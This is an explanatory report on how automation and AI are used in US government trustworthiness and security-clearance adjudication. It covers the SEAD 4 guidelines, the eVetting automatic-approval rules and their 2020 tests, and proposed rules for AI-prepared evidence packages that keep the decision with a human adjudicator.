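# Human adjudication as the limit on AI in decisions about whether a person can be trusted

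## Trustworthiness determinations and the people who make them

A trustworthiness determination is an official or contractual finding on whether an organization can rely on a person, for example with state secrets, a public post, a benefit or a loan. Governments and firms make such findings in large numbers, and artificial intelligence (AI) now prepares much of the material behind them. It searches records, picks out discrepancies, ranks people by estimated risk and drafts summaries. A common design rule limits AI to supplying information and leaves the decision to a person. The protection this rule gives depends on what that person does with the information.

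Personnel vetting in the US government is a useful first example because its criteria are public and because some people gather the facts and others weigh them. All federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces go through it. The largest vetting agency, the Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), conducts around two million background investigations a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

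### Suitability, fitness and clearance eligibility

*Adjudications*, a public guide from DCSA, defines adjudication as covering five possible findings. A person may be found suitable for government employment, fit to work for the government as a contractor employee, eligible for access to classified information, eligible to hold a sensitive position, or eligible to access government buildings and computer systems.

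Suitability concerns a person's character and conduct, and their likely effect on the integrity or efficiency of government service. Applicants to the competitive service, which holds most federal jobs and fills them through open, merit-based hiring, need a suitability determination. The standards stand in a federal regulation, Part 731 of Title 5. The Office of Personnel Management finalized a new version in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June. (The council is the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0 is the name of the reform.)

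Fitness is much the same as suitability, but applies to people outside the competitive service, such as contractors and many intelligence staff. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues note in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND Corporation guide, that each agency sets its own fitness standards, which mirror the suitability regulation.

Security clearance eligibility is a finding that a person is able and willing to safeguard classified information. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose leak could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Someone can be suitable for a government job and still be ineligible for a clearance. Before an eligible person can see classified information, the sponsoring agency must grant the clearance, and the person must need that particular information for their work.

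### Investigation and adjudication

An applicant for a clearance fills in a detailed questionnaire. An investigator then checks the answers, searches records and databases and, if the position requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The investigator sends a case file of the findings to an adjudicator, a trained official authorized to weigh the evidence and make the determination. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, tell applicants that investigators "do not make adjudicative decisions". Investigators record derogatory information, meaning anything that might count against the person, as well as anything that might mitigate it.

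Investigation and adjudication are divided between people more than between institutions. DCSA conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues, and is responsible for 85 percent of national security clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

After a favorable decision, agencies enroll the person in continuous vetting, a set of automated checks against criminal, credit, travel and other records. Roughly 80 percent of workers can start their jobs before that decision on a preliminary determination, a provisional decision based on partial data, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council warns that its data on this are incomplete.

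Finding and sorting records is fact-gathering, so in principle AI belongs in investigation rather than adjudication. The two roles are less separate in practice, because an investigator who chooses which discrepancy to pursue shapes what the adjudicator will weigh. Software that selects the records has the same influence.

### The adjudicative guidelines

Adjudicators decide clearance cases under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, usually shortened to SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence holds the title of Security Executive Agent. The directive, published as the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), gives all executive-branch agencies a single set of criteria under thirteen headings:

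- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behavior, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline states a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify an applicant and conditions that may mitigate the concern. Guideline F, for example, covers finances. Its concern is that failure to pay debts may point to poor self-control or disregard for rules, and that a person deep in debt is at greater risk of doing something illegal for money. Nine conditions can count against the applicant, including inability to pay debts, unwillingness to pay them, failure to file tax returns, borrowing to gamble, and wealth that no known income explains. Seven conditions can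 count in the applicant's favor. The debt may have come from events largely beyond the person's control, such as a job loss or a medical emergency, if the person then acted responsibly. The person may also be keeping to a good-faith repayment plan, or have documents that support a dispute over the debt.

Suppose two applicants each owe $40,000 on overdue accounts. One fell behind after a long hospital stay, contacted the creditors and has kept up payments for a year. The other borrowed the money to gamble and hid the losses. Their cases are very different under Guideline F, even though their credit reports could look much alike.

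The adjudicator then has to consider the guidelines together. Under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept, they weigh all available and reliable information about someone's life, favorable and unfavorable, past and present. They assess any conduct against nine factors, including its seriousness, how recent and frequent it was, the person's age at the time, the motive, signs of rehabilitation and the chance that it will happen again. If the person already holds a clearance, it also matters whether they reported the problem themselves and answered questions truthfully. The result must be "an overall common sense judgment". Besides approving or denying, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future incidents, or approval with an exception where a protective measure can manage the risk. Applicants who are denied may have a right of appeal.

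One instruction settles close cases. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

### Why the judgment resists rules

A programmer could turn some of this into rules, and an appendix to the directive does contain a few fixed bars to eligibility, but most of the text is harder to convert. Under Guideline F, old financial trouble can cease to matter if it happened "so long ago" that it is unlikely to recur, but the guideline gives no number of years. The directive also assigns no weights. One concern can be enough for a denial, as can several small ones that would not be enough alone, and good conduct elsewhere in the person's life can offset them. Anyone who set the number of years or the weights in software would be making policy that the directive leaves to the adjudicator.

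The facts that matter most are also often missing from databases. A court record may show an arrest and its date, but it seldom shows why the person acted as they did, whether someone pressured them or whether they have changed. The adjudicator may have only the applicant's own explanation to go on. The finding is also partly a forecast of the applicant's conduct, combined with a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects because their missions differ.

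Discretion lets officials treat similar people differently, which is also an argument for rules. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that people with similar backgrounds may receive different determinations from different agencies. Some files also contain almost nothing to weigh. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March describes how agencies already use software with approved business rules to clear certain cases with no issues, or only low-risk ones, without manual review. The case for human judgment is strongest when a file contains derogatory information whose meaning is disputed.

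### The design rule and its vocabulary

SEAD 4 already contains the main elements of the design rule. Trained adjudicative personnel must determine eligibility, and the agency with adjudicative authority remains responsible for the result. The directive also provides a precedent for limiting the use of machine readings. A polygraph result can prompt questions, but an agency may not take adverse action solely on the examiner's technical reading of the charts if there is no other significant information.

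AI makes the boundary between information and decision harder to locate. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a DCSA official described the agency's aim as having AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result up to a human. What reaches the human matters a good deal, so four kinds of output need separate names.

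A **flag** only marks an item for a person to review. A **score** is a number that ranks a person by estimated risk or reliability. A **recommendation** proposes an outcome to the adjudicator. An **evidence package** is a set of source documents and findings that AI assembles for the adjudicator to check. For the applicant with the gambling debts, a flag might point to three accounts in collections. A score might place the applicant in the riskiest tenth of all cases, and a recommendation might be to deny eligibility under Guideline F. The evidence package would hold the credit report, the account statements and the applicant's own answers.

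The form of the machine's output affects how hard it is for an adjudicator to disagree. An adjudicator who clears someone after a recommendation to deny has rejected a stated conclusion and may have to explain why, whereas a flag only raises a question for the adjudicator to answer. A decision that departs from the machine's output in this way is an **override**.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an adjudicator might accept a high risk score even though the file contains proof that the applicant paid the debts last year. **Meaningful review** is review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result. An official who signs whatever the system produces complies with the wording of the design rule but does not provide meaningful review.

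### Four outcomes of screening

Any screening for problems, by a person or a machine, can end in four ways. The figures in the table are invented. They assume 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom have a real problem, and a system that flags 90 percent of those 20 and 5 percent of the other 980.

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| System marks the file | Hit: 18 | False alarm: 49 |
| System does not mark the file | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 931 |

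The system in this example is fairly accurate, yet only 18 of the 67 marked files, about 27 percent, contain a real problem. Real problems are rare, so even a low error rate on clean files produces more false alarms than hits. An adjudicator who reviews the marked files can correct the false alarms, but the two missed problems will not be found unless someone also reviews unmarked files. A more sensitive system would miss fewer problems but produce more false alarms.

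The instruction to resolve doubt in favor of national security means accepting false alarms to avoid misses. It may also give a machine's output extra force, because a flag can create a doubt that the adjudicator then has to remove before approving the applicant.

Some screening looks for clean files to approve, so a "hit" can mean a correct approval, as it does in one source used later. In that source, a wrongly approved file, which is a miss in the table above, is a false alarm.

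### The pressure to automate

Delay is the most common argument for giving machines more of the work. Czyz testified in February 2026 that agencies took an average of 206 days to complete initial Top Secret clearances in January to March 2025, even with the slowest tenth of cases left out, against a goal of 114 days, and that they had missed their goals in nearly every phase of the process. The Performance Accountability Council reported that high-risk cases, the category that includes Top Secret, took 148 days in January to March 2026, a large improvement but still nearly double a new target of 75. Contractors waited longer, at 227 days for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, according to *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), an article on the trade site ClearanceJobs. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it examined was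 inaccurate and that much of the reporting for 2020 to 2024 had understated the real times, so part of the apparent slowdown up to 2025 may come from better counting. Automated checks also create work. Czyz said that continuous vetting alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in April to June 2025, and the Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA's pending investigations arising from alerts tripled to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026. In its strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, DCSA plans to route cases to adjudicators by risk and give them decision-support tools. The council wants software to adjudicate low-risk cases so that people can spend their time on the difficult ones.

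## Automatic approval of clean files at the US Defense Department

Since 2010 the Defense Department has used software to approve some vetting files without an adjudicator reading them. Electronic adjudication, or eAdjudication, is one-way automation, meaning the software may approve a file but only a human may refuse one. It follows the design rule for refusals but not for approvals. It applies fixed rules that officials wrote and, unlike the newer AI tools at DCSA, does not use machine learning.

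The legal authority for automatic approval comes from an executive order of June 2008. It amended the older order on access to classified information to permit "appropriate automated procedures" for deciding eligibility, according to *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation* (Youpa, Baweja and colleagues, 2018).

### How a file passes

The software examines two documents, the applicant's questionnaire and a summary of what each investigative check found. Officials from several agencies drew up a list of permissible values, meaning the answers and results that need no human attention. The list differs by type of investigation. Tier 3 investigations support Secret clearances, and Tier 1 investigations support suitability, fitness and building-access decisions for non-sensitive jobs.

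Youpa and colleagues describe five steps for a Tier 3 file under the rules that officials approved in 2016:

1. The software confirms that it can read the file, that the name and Social Security number are present, and that the file contains only the expected kinds of checks. The investigating agency must also have given the case the code G, for "no issues".
2. It compares the questionnaire with the permissible answers. An applicant must have answered "no", for example, to questions about illegal drug use and delinquent debt.
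3. It compares the result of each investigative check with the permissible results. A missing check counts as an exception, and so does an unexpected one.
4. It searches internal security records for incidents reported since the investigation began.
5. If it has found no exception, it issues a favorable determination. A single exception sends the file to a human adjudicator.

The software cannot refuse anyone or weigh mitigating circumstances. It would send both applicants with $40,000 in overdue debts, the hospital patient and the gambler, to a human, who would apply Guideline F.

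Many exceptions are trivial. An applicant fails the automatic check for misremembering the month they graduated or for having a close relative with foreign citizenship. The officials who wrote the list accepted many unnecessary referrals to avoid wrong approvals.

### The 2020 tests

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department research group, looked for ways to reduce those referrals. *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020) used 6,331 Tier 3 files and 2,694 Tier 1 files, most from investigations that closed in autumn 2018. Human adjudicators had already decided every case. The researchers ran the files through the existing rules, then tested eight different sets of rule changes.

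The researchers treated the human decision as the correct answer. A false alarm was a file that a human had approved but the software referred for human review. A potential miss was a file that the software approved but a human had not. A "hit" was a file that both approved. The researchers also called false alarms "incorrect unfavorable determinations", which makes them sound worse than they are, because the applicant has to wait for a human but has not been refused.

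| | Tier 3 | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Files tested | 6,331 | 2,694 |
| Approved by software, original rules | 224 (3.5%) | 428 (15.9%) |
| Approved by software, final rules | 787 (12.4%) | 945 (35.1%) |
| False alarms, original rules | 6,106 (96.5%) | 2,254 (83.7%) |
| False alarms, final rules | 5,543 (87.6%) | 1,737 (64.5%) |
| Unfavorable human outcomes | 1 | 12 |
| Potential misses | 0 | 0 |

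The original rules were extremely cautious. Investigators had found no issues in 2,084 of the Tier 3 files, yet the software approved only 224.

The study's summary gives reductions in false alarms of 8.9 percent for Tier 3 and 19 percent for Tier 1. These are percentage points, measured against all the files in each sample. The number of false alarms fell by about 9 percent for Tier 3 and 23 percent for Tier 1. The Tier 1 rates may differ from those in real operation, because the researchers had to switch off two faulty rules, on drug use and dual citizenship, that made every file fail in the test software.

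Some changes corrected plain mistakes in the rules. Boys under 18 had been failing because they had not registered for military conscription, which the law does not yet require of them, and correcting this let five more Tier 3 files pass. Other changes involved more judgment, such as accepting "undeliverable" as the result of an inquiry to an employer, which means a file can count as clean even if the employer never received the inquiry. The researchers attributed much of the gain in one Tier 3 test to this change.

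The last Tier 3 change made files with the seriousness code E eligible for automatic approval, provided they met all the other rules. Baweja and colleagues describe this code as "other disqualifying issues", and nearly 45 percent of the Tier 3 sample had it. The researchers had noticed that E files tended to raise the same kinds of exceptions as G files. The change added 196 approvals, but it would also have relaxed the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) requirement that only G files could qualify.

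The summary misstates the percentage of Tier 1 files that had a favorable human outcome. It gives the figure as 2,682 files, or 91 percent of the sample, which would leave hundreds of unfavorable ones. The percentage appears to be based on the 2,965 files that the researchers started with, before they removed 271 whose outcomes were missing or unclear. Of the 2,694 files they tested, 2,682 (99.6 percent) had a favorable outcome and 12 had an unfavorable one.

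### What zero misses can show

Baweja and colleagues found no potential misses under any set of rules and judged the Tier 1 changes to be relatively low-risk. The Tier 3 sample could hardly have produced a miss, because only a file with an unfavorable human outcome can become one, and the sample contained a single such file. That case was still unfinished when sampled, as the government had sent the applicant a Statement of Reasons, which explains the concerns that may lead to denial, and was waiting for a reply.

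A program that approved 787 of the 6,331 files at random would have had about an 88 percent chance of avoiding that one file and so achieving the same perfect record.

The Tier 1 result is better evidence. Random approval of 945 files would have avoided all 12 unfavorable ones less than 1 percent of the time, so the rules do reflect something that human adjudicators notice. But most of the 12 cases were mild. Seven people were approved with counseling or a warning, four were approved for an access card after further review by their own part of the department, and only one was denied.

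The number of refused files that a convincing test would need follows from a short calculation. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of files deserving refusal that the software would approve. If researchers test *n* such files, drawn at random, the chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that *m* is below 1 percent, they need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This gives

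*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 refused files without a single miss. By the same formula, one file without a miss is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 percent, and 12 files are compatible with a rate of up to 22 percent.

The program looks better if error is measured as the share of approved files that a human would have refused. There were none among the 787 approved files, so the true share is very likely below 0.4 percent. However, unfavorable outcomes made up only 0.016 percent of the whole Tier 3 sample, so a program that approved every file would have had an error rate of just that much.

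Baweja and colleagues acknowledged that with so few unfavorable outcomes, the tests could not rule out misses, and wrote that officials should also consider the risk of each rule change on its own merits. They used files that were convenient to obtain rather than a random sample of defense personnel. They chose Tier 3 files with recently completed determinations, which may have left out contested cases that take longer to finish. The Tier 1 exclusions probably removed some of the most useful files, including 246 cases that the department's central adjudication office had passed to another part of the department, which it does when it cannot readily approve someone.

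At the rate in the Tier 3 sample, researchers would need about 1.9 million files to find 300 unfavorable outcomes. Deliberately collecting denied cases and running the rules on those would be far easier than drawing a larger sample of the same kind. Youpa and colleagues recommended such research in 2018, two years before the later study appeared.

### Past human decisions as the standard

Even with three hundred denied files, the tests would have a second problem, because they measure agreement with adjudicators. If an adjudicator approved someone who had hidden a gambling debt, and the software approved the same file, the study would count this as a hit although both were wrong. If an adjudicator refused a reliable person out of excessive caution, the software's correct approval would count as a miss.

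Later conduct would be a better standard, but it is available only for people who were approved. Someone who never receives access cannot misuse it, so nobody learns whether the refusal was necessary. Continuous vetting does produce later information about approved people, and researchers could use it to compare how often serious alerts arise among people the software approved and similar people a human approved. The PERSEREC tests compared only decisions and did not follow anyone after approval.

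Automatic approval also makes the software harder to check. Before the software goes into operation, every file has a human outcome for comparison, but afterwards the approved files have none unless someone reviews them. In the first years of eAdjudication, the department periodically had humans adjudicate a random 1 percent of the approved files, and Youpa and colleagues recommended regular audits of the later versions. The auditors would have to stay attentive while almost never finding a file that should not have been approved.

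### Use in 2026

The government still uses the system, now called eVetting, and is expanding it. DCSA's *e-Adjudication*, a page for customer agencies, lists Tier 1 and Tier 3 investigations and Tier 3 reinvestigations, though reinvestigations matter less now because DCSA stopped offering most of them at the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA added Tier 2, for moderate-risk public trust positions, in the first quarter of 2026, under rules issued the year before. Neither DCSA nor the council lists Tier 5, the investigation for Top Secret clearances, although the PERSEREC researchers had suggested extending the rules to it.

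In a March 2026 memorandum, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, OPM's suitability director told agencies to deploy the software fully where it is available (Knouff, 2026). Knouff reported that 34 agencies had used it for 102,100 favorable adjudications in fiscal year 2025. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number of agencies had risen to 39 by the end of June 2026. The target is 68, with full adoption due by October.

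Overbaugh told Congress in *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) that DCSA's workload included 426,400 Secret-level and 423,300 suitability investigations. If the automatic approvals cover a similar period and similar cases, software approved roughly one file in eight.

The early accounts describe a screen for clean cases only, but eVetting now also clears some with low-risk issues. When officials write a rule that lets a low-risk issue through, they make a judgment about mitigation once, in advance, for everyone. Baweja and colleagues suggested that software could consider the number, size and age of the debts in a person's credit report. Credit reports are the largest source of exceptions apart from the seriousness code and unexpected checks. The software would then need a cutoff for how old a debt must be, which SEAD 4 deliberately leaves open. Baweja and colleagues also thought that language-processing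 software might distinguish a wrong job title from a more serious discrepancy in someone's employment history.

DCSA also planned to introduce automated preliminary determinations in August 2026. These would let software approve people to start work before their investigations are complete.

### For and against one-way automation

Human review of these files changes very few outcomes. In the Tier 3 sample, adjudicators approved 6,330 of 6,331 people, and the software had referred almost all of them. Every referral takes an adjudicator's time and delays the applicant. ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that Secret cases spent an average of 117 days in adjudication, about twice as long as in investigation. Clean files probably move faster than average, so automatic approval would save less than 117 days per file. The Performance Accountability Council puts the saving at over 20 days for the Tier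 2 cases that qualify. An early Defense Department estimate, which Youpa and colleagues cite, valued the adjudicators' time saved at nearly $3.2 million, the salaries of more than 28 full-time staff.

The arrangement also limits how much a software error can harm applicants. A faulty rule can delay someone's job, but the government can't refuse them until a person has read the file.

The main objection to one-way automation is that it lets the machine wrongly approve people, which is the error SEAD 4 is designed above all to prevent. Defenders can answer that the rules treat every exception as a doubt and send it to a human. This answer is strong while the list of permissible values is narrow, but it weakens each time officials widen the list. Rules that check items separately could also approve a file with several small issues, even though SEAD 4 allows several small concerns to add up to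 a denial.

Another objection is that no person decides these cases. DCSA's strategy promises that "people will own every trust decision". OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) requires adjudicators to use the whole-person concept where it applies, seek missing information and offer to step aside if they have a conflict of interest. No one does any of this for an automatically approved file. Officials can fairly claim to own the rules, and that may be enough for an empty file, which contains nothing to weigh. It is less satisfactory for a file with a low-risk issue, which a person might have asked about.

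The delays also fall unevenly. People with foreign family ties may well be approved eventually, but they are more likely to have to wait. In the Tier 3 sample, the rule on relatives' citizenship produced 1,114 exceptions, most often because of relatives with Mexican citizenship. None of the eight tests changed that rule. The researchers did try accepting naturalized citizens and citizens born abroad, but a separate Tier 1 rule requiring birth in the United States remained.

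Knouff told agencies that they should base any decision not to use the software on "demonstrable data" rather than internal preferences. This puts the burden of proof on agencies with doubts, even though the published tests contained only one clear denial. An agency worried about wrong approvals would have to gather the missing evidence itself, by running the rules on cases it has denied or paying adjudicators to reread files the software has approved.

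## AI-prepared evidence for security clearance adjudicators

eVetting's fixed rules can approve a file only when it contains little or nothing to weigh. For files that need human judgment, DCSA wants AI to gather and sort the evidence before an adjudicator reads it.

### What DCSA has announced

Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, said at a conference in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours, according to DiMolfetta. The software would make many "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person as a package of evidence. Nehmer did not name the AI systems.

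He said the package would let a senior analyst say "this is exactly the conclusion I will come to", which leaves some doubt about its purpose. The package may hold the material from which the analyst works out a conclusion. Or the software may predict the analyst's conclusion and collect support for it, which would make the package a recommendation.

DCSA published its strategic plan the same month. In it, DCSA promises that people will own every trust decision and calls for "human-derived decisions", but it also aims to increase throughput. It expects its risk-based routing and decision-support tools to maximize adjudicators' productivity, and it wants average processing times to beat the government-wide targets. It also wants at least ten AI pilots in regular use by the end of March 2027, each with measurable savings in cost or time.

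The plan's section on personnel vetting says DCSA will "prove the quality" behind its faster work, but none of the four outcomes it lists measures quality. Another section promises automated audit trails and alerts for missing documents or overdue reviews. These would show whether staff followed the procedure, but not whether their decisions were right. The plan sets no target for how often adjudicators should find errors in the AI's work, and it does not mention overrides. A tool that saved time because adjudicators had stopped opening the source documents would count as a success under this plan.

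ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's New Strategic Plan Puts Delivery Deadlines on Security Clearance Modernization* (2026) took the promise about ownership to mean that humans remain responsible for final decisions, and conceded that meeting every target might be a "moonshot". Some use of AI predates the plan. David Cattler, who directed DCSA until September 2025, acknowledged that the agency was using it in background investigations, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. (A separate project on polygraph interviews currently excludes language models and the analysis of faces and voices, according to Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026).)

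### People or companies

Nehmer estimated that DCSA would have to process about 43,000 clearance requests a year. DiMolfetta describes the tools as serving both people and companies but does not say which the figure covers. It cannot cover everyone who needs a clearance, because Overbaugh counted 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, about thirteen times as many in total.

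The 43,000 requests are probably mostly from companies, although new contractors will also bring employees who need clearances. Nehmer linked the figure to an overhaul of defense purchasing that encourages officials to buy from the commercial market. DCSA checks whether contractors are under foreign ownership, control or influence, and the law firm Pillsbury expects a new rule to raise the number of companies subject to this oversight from about 2,000 to over 40,000.

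DCSA has few people for this work. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the agency relied on just over 470 industrial security staff, who carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of contractors in fiscal year 2025. Divided evenly among them, 43,000 requests would add about 90 a year per person. Pillsbury notes that DCSA has enlarged the unit that handles foreign-ownership cases, but the June plan allows only 14 calendar days for 90 percent of company vetting. A Senate bill would add still more companies by lowering the contract threshold for ownership disclosure from $5 million to $500,000, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

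Results from company vetting may not carry over to people. Tracing who owns a firm can be laborious, but someone can usually confirm the answer in corporate records. Software that does this well could still be poor at finding the evidence that explains why a person stopped paying their debts.

### Alerts from continuous vetting

People who already hold clearances also create work, because continuous vetting produces an alert when, for example, a court records an arrest or a lender reports a default. Cattler told a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2024), that DCSA had completed 668,000 adjudications in the previous year and was continuously vetting 3.8 million people. Milancy Harris, then acting under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, testified that the checks found worrying behavior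 significantly sooner than periodic reinvestigations had.

Finding problems sooner means handling many alerts. Czyz reported 100,000 a quarter for 2025, or roughly 1,600 every working day. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA was extending the checks to more employees outside national security positions, so the number will probably grow.

In principle, an alert only flags a record for someone to review. But a person or software must first decide whether the record belongs to the right person, whether DCSA already knows about it and whether it is serious enough to pursue. AI could do much of this sorting. It can save an adjudicator time by merging two reports of the same unpaid loan, but if it merges two different loans from the same bank, it hides one of them. If the software wrongly dismisses an alert, no adjudicator will see the mistake unless DCSA has people check a sample of the dismissed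 alerts.

In an August 2025 webinar, James Shappell, director of DCSA's insider-threat center, described one way to organize the sorting. According to MeriTalk, he said the center was matching its data to "structured professional judgment" tools. These are lists of factors that research has linked to a particular danger, such as workplace violence (WAVR-21) or terrorist radicalization (TRAP-18). A trained assessor considers each factor and then forms an overall judgment. Shappell said the matching would reveal gaps in the data and bring a human analyst in sooner. Software can collect evidence under each factor without changing this method, but if it also adds up the factors, the result is a score rather than an assessor's judgment.

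### One file in four forms

An invented file shows how much the form of the output matters. Suppose an applicant for a Secret clearance lost her job in April 2025 and had emergency surgery the following month. Her credit report, dated March 2026, lists three accounts in collections:

- $11,200 owed to a hospital
- $5,100 owed on a credit card
- $2,100 owed to a collection agency

The total is $18,400. The applicant listed the first two debts on her questionnaire but not the third. The file also contains a letter confirming the layoff, a repayment agreement with the hospital from September 2025, and bank statements showing six payments of $250. The agency's account has the same date as the hospital's and may be part of the same bill. Nothing in the file explains what happened with the credit card.

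| Output | What the adjudicator sees | What the adjudicator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Three accounts in collections. Review under Guideline F." | Whether the credit report lists the accounts |
| Sourced summary | Each debt, payment and discrepancy, with a link to the document, and a note that nothing explains the credit card debt | Each statement, against its document |
| Score | "Financial risk: 84 out of 100" | Very little within the file |
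| Recommendation | "Deny under Guideline F. Applicant has $18,400 in unresolved debts and concealed one of them." | The stated reasons, after reading the conclusion |

The flag is accurate but saves little work, because the adjudicator still has to read the rest of the file to learn about the surgery and the repayment plan.

This file needs the sourced summary. With it, an adjudicator can open the repayment agreement, compare it with the bank statements and see that she made the payments. They can also see that the total she owes is uncertain. If the agency's account duplicates part of the hospital bill and the credit report does not yet reflect the six payments, she owes $14,800 rather than $18,400.

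A score of 84 could be statistically sound and still leave the adjudicator with nothing to check. It does not reveal whether the software counted the $2,100 twice or gave any weight to the repayment plan. DCSA would also find the score hard to validate because, as with eVetting, it can observe later conduct only for people it approved. Even a validated score would describe a group of people, while Guideline F asks what caused this applicant's debts and how she responded. (Child-welfare agencies and courts have more experience with giving such scores to the people who decide.)

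The recommendation is wrong in a different way, because "unresolved" leaves out the repayment plan and "concealed" assumes the omission was deliberate. "Concealed" could harm her more than the debts themselves, since deliberately leaving something off the questionnaire falls under personal conduct, another of the thirteen guidelines. A careful adjudicator could catch both errors, but they would then be deciding whether the software is wrong, when their task was to find out what happened.

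There is a reasonable case for recommendations. A recommendation with reasons gives an adjudicator more to test than a flag alone, and software that treats like cases alike could reduce the differences between adjudicators' decisions. DCSA could get some of this consistency without recommendations if every package addressed the conditions of Guideline F in the same order.

### Rules for an evidence package

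The errors in this file suggest five rules for a package that informs an adjudicator without deciding for them.

Every factual claim should link to the exact place in the document that supports it. A list of sources at the end is much less useful, because the adjudicator has to work out which source supports which claim. If each package contained twenty claims and each claim took a minute to check, the 142,800 Top Secret investigations of 2025 would need about 47,600 hours of checking, roughly the yearly work of 26 people. Some claims would take far longer, but checking still seems feasible if DCSA plans for it.

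The package should also show what is missing and what counts in the applicant's favor. For each of the seven mitigating conditions in Guideline F, it could record whether the software found evidence, searched and found none, or did not search. An adjudicator who reads only "no evidence of repayment" cannot tell whether the applicant made no payments or the software failed to open the bank statements.

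The package should state each uncertainty next to the claim it affects. An adjudicator who reads "Possible duplicate, same date, creditor not confirmed" knows what to find out, while a confidence rating for the whole file would work much like a score. Clearance adjudicators must resolve doubt in favor of national security, so a doubt about whether the software read a record correctly could count against the applicant. The package should make clear whether the doubt concerns the record or the person, and name the inquiry that might settle it. In this case a call to the hospital would probably be enough.

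The evidence package should separate facts from inferences. The applicant did not list the third account. Concluding that she hid it is an inference, and a weak one if she thought the account was part of the hospital bill. Software that drafts fluent summaries can easily combine the two in a single sentence, such as "the applicant failed to disclose a debt". A better package would state the omission, then list the possible explanations separately with the evidence for each.

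Finally, the package should not suggest an outcome, even indirectly through cues such as a red banner or the label "high risk". The routing system in DCSA's plan sensibly sends difficult cases to experienced adjudicators, but an adjudicator who can see that the software put a file in the riskiest tier has in effect received a score.

These rules make a package longer and slower to read than a recommendation, which puts them in tension with DCSA's targets for throughput.

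### How small decisions add up

Nehmer's phrase "little tiny decisions" makes each step sound harmless. For the applicant with the hospital bill, the steps might include deciding whether the credit report is hers, whether two accounts refer to the same debt, when the debt began, and whether a bank transfer matches the repayment agreement. A package might easily need twenty such decisions.

If each decision is correct with probability *p*, and the errors are independent of one another, then all *n* decisions are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. For twenty decisions that are each 98 percent reliable, this gives

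0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About a third of the packages would contain at least one error, or about 47,500 a year across 142,800 Top Secret investigations. For 95 percent of packages to have no errors, each decision would have to be correct about 99.7 percent of the time.

Human review improves these numbers, but how much depends on how carefully people check. If adjudicators caught and corrected half of all errors, the share of fully correct packages would rise from 67 to about 82 percent. If they caught and corrected nine in ten, it would rise to about 96 percent.

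The calculation has limits because many errors would not matter, such as a wrong month for the start of a loan, and errors may not be independent. In the extreme case where all twenty decisions succeed or fail together, 98 percent of packages would be fully correct, but the other 2 percent would be wrong throughout. This might happen if the software attached another person's credit report to the file. Every later finding would then agree with the first error, and an adjudicator could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

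Mistakes are also harder to find when the software makes them early, while selecting evidence. An adjudicator can catch a misread amount by following the link, but if the software has already excluded the repayment agreement as irrelevant, the summary contains neither the agreement nor a link to it.

### Selection and omission

A package can also mislead when everything in it is correct. Here are two summaries of the same invented file:

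- The applicant has three accounts in collections, totaling $18,400 on her credit report. She did not list one of them. No document explains the credit card debt.
- The applicant lost her job in April 2025 and had surgery in May. In September she agreed on a repayment plan with the hospital, and she has made six payments.

Every sentence in both summaries is true and could link to its source. Neither summary recommends an outcome or gives a score, but the two would probably lead many readers toward different decisions. An adjudicator who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect that a repayment plan existed.

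Government purchasing has a similar problem. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that receives twenty technical proposals of several hundred pages each and uses AI to summarize them for its evaluators. It warns that even a capable system may expose the agency to losing bidders' challenges to the award if the agency cannot show that officials exercised independent judgment. That would be hard to show if the evaluators had read only what the software selected.

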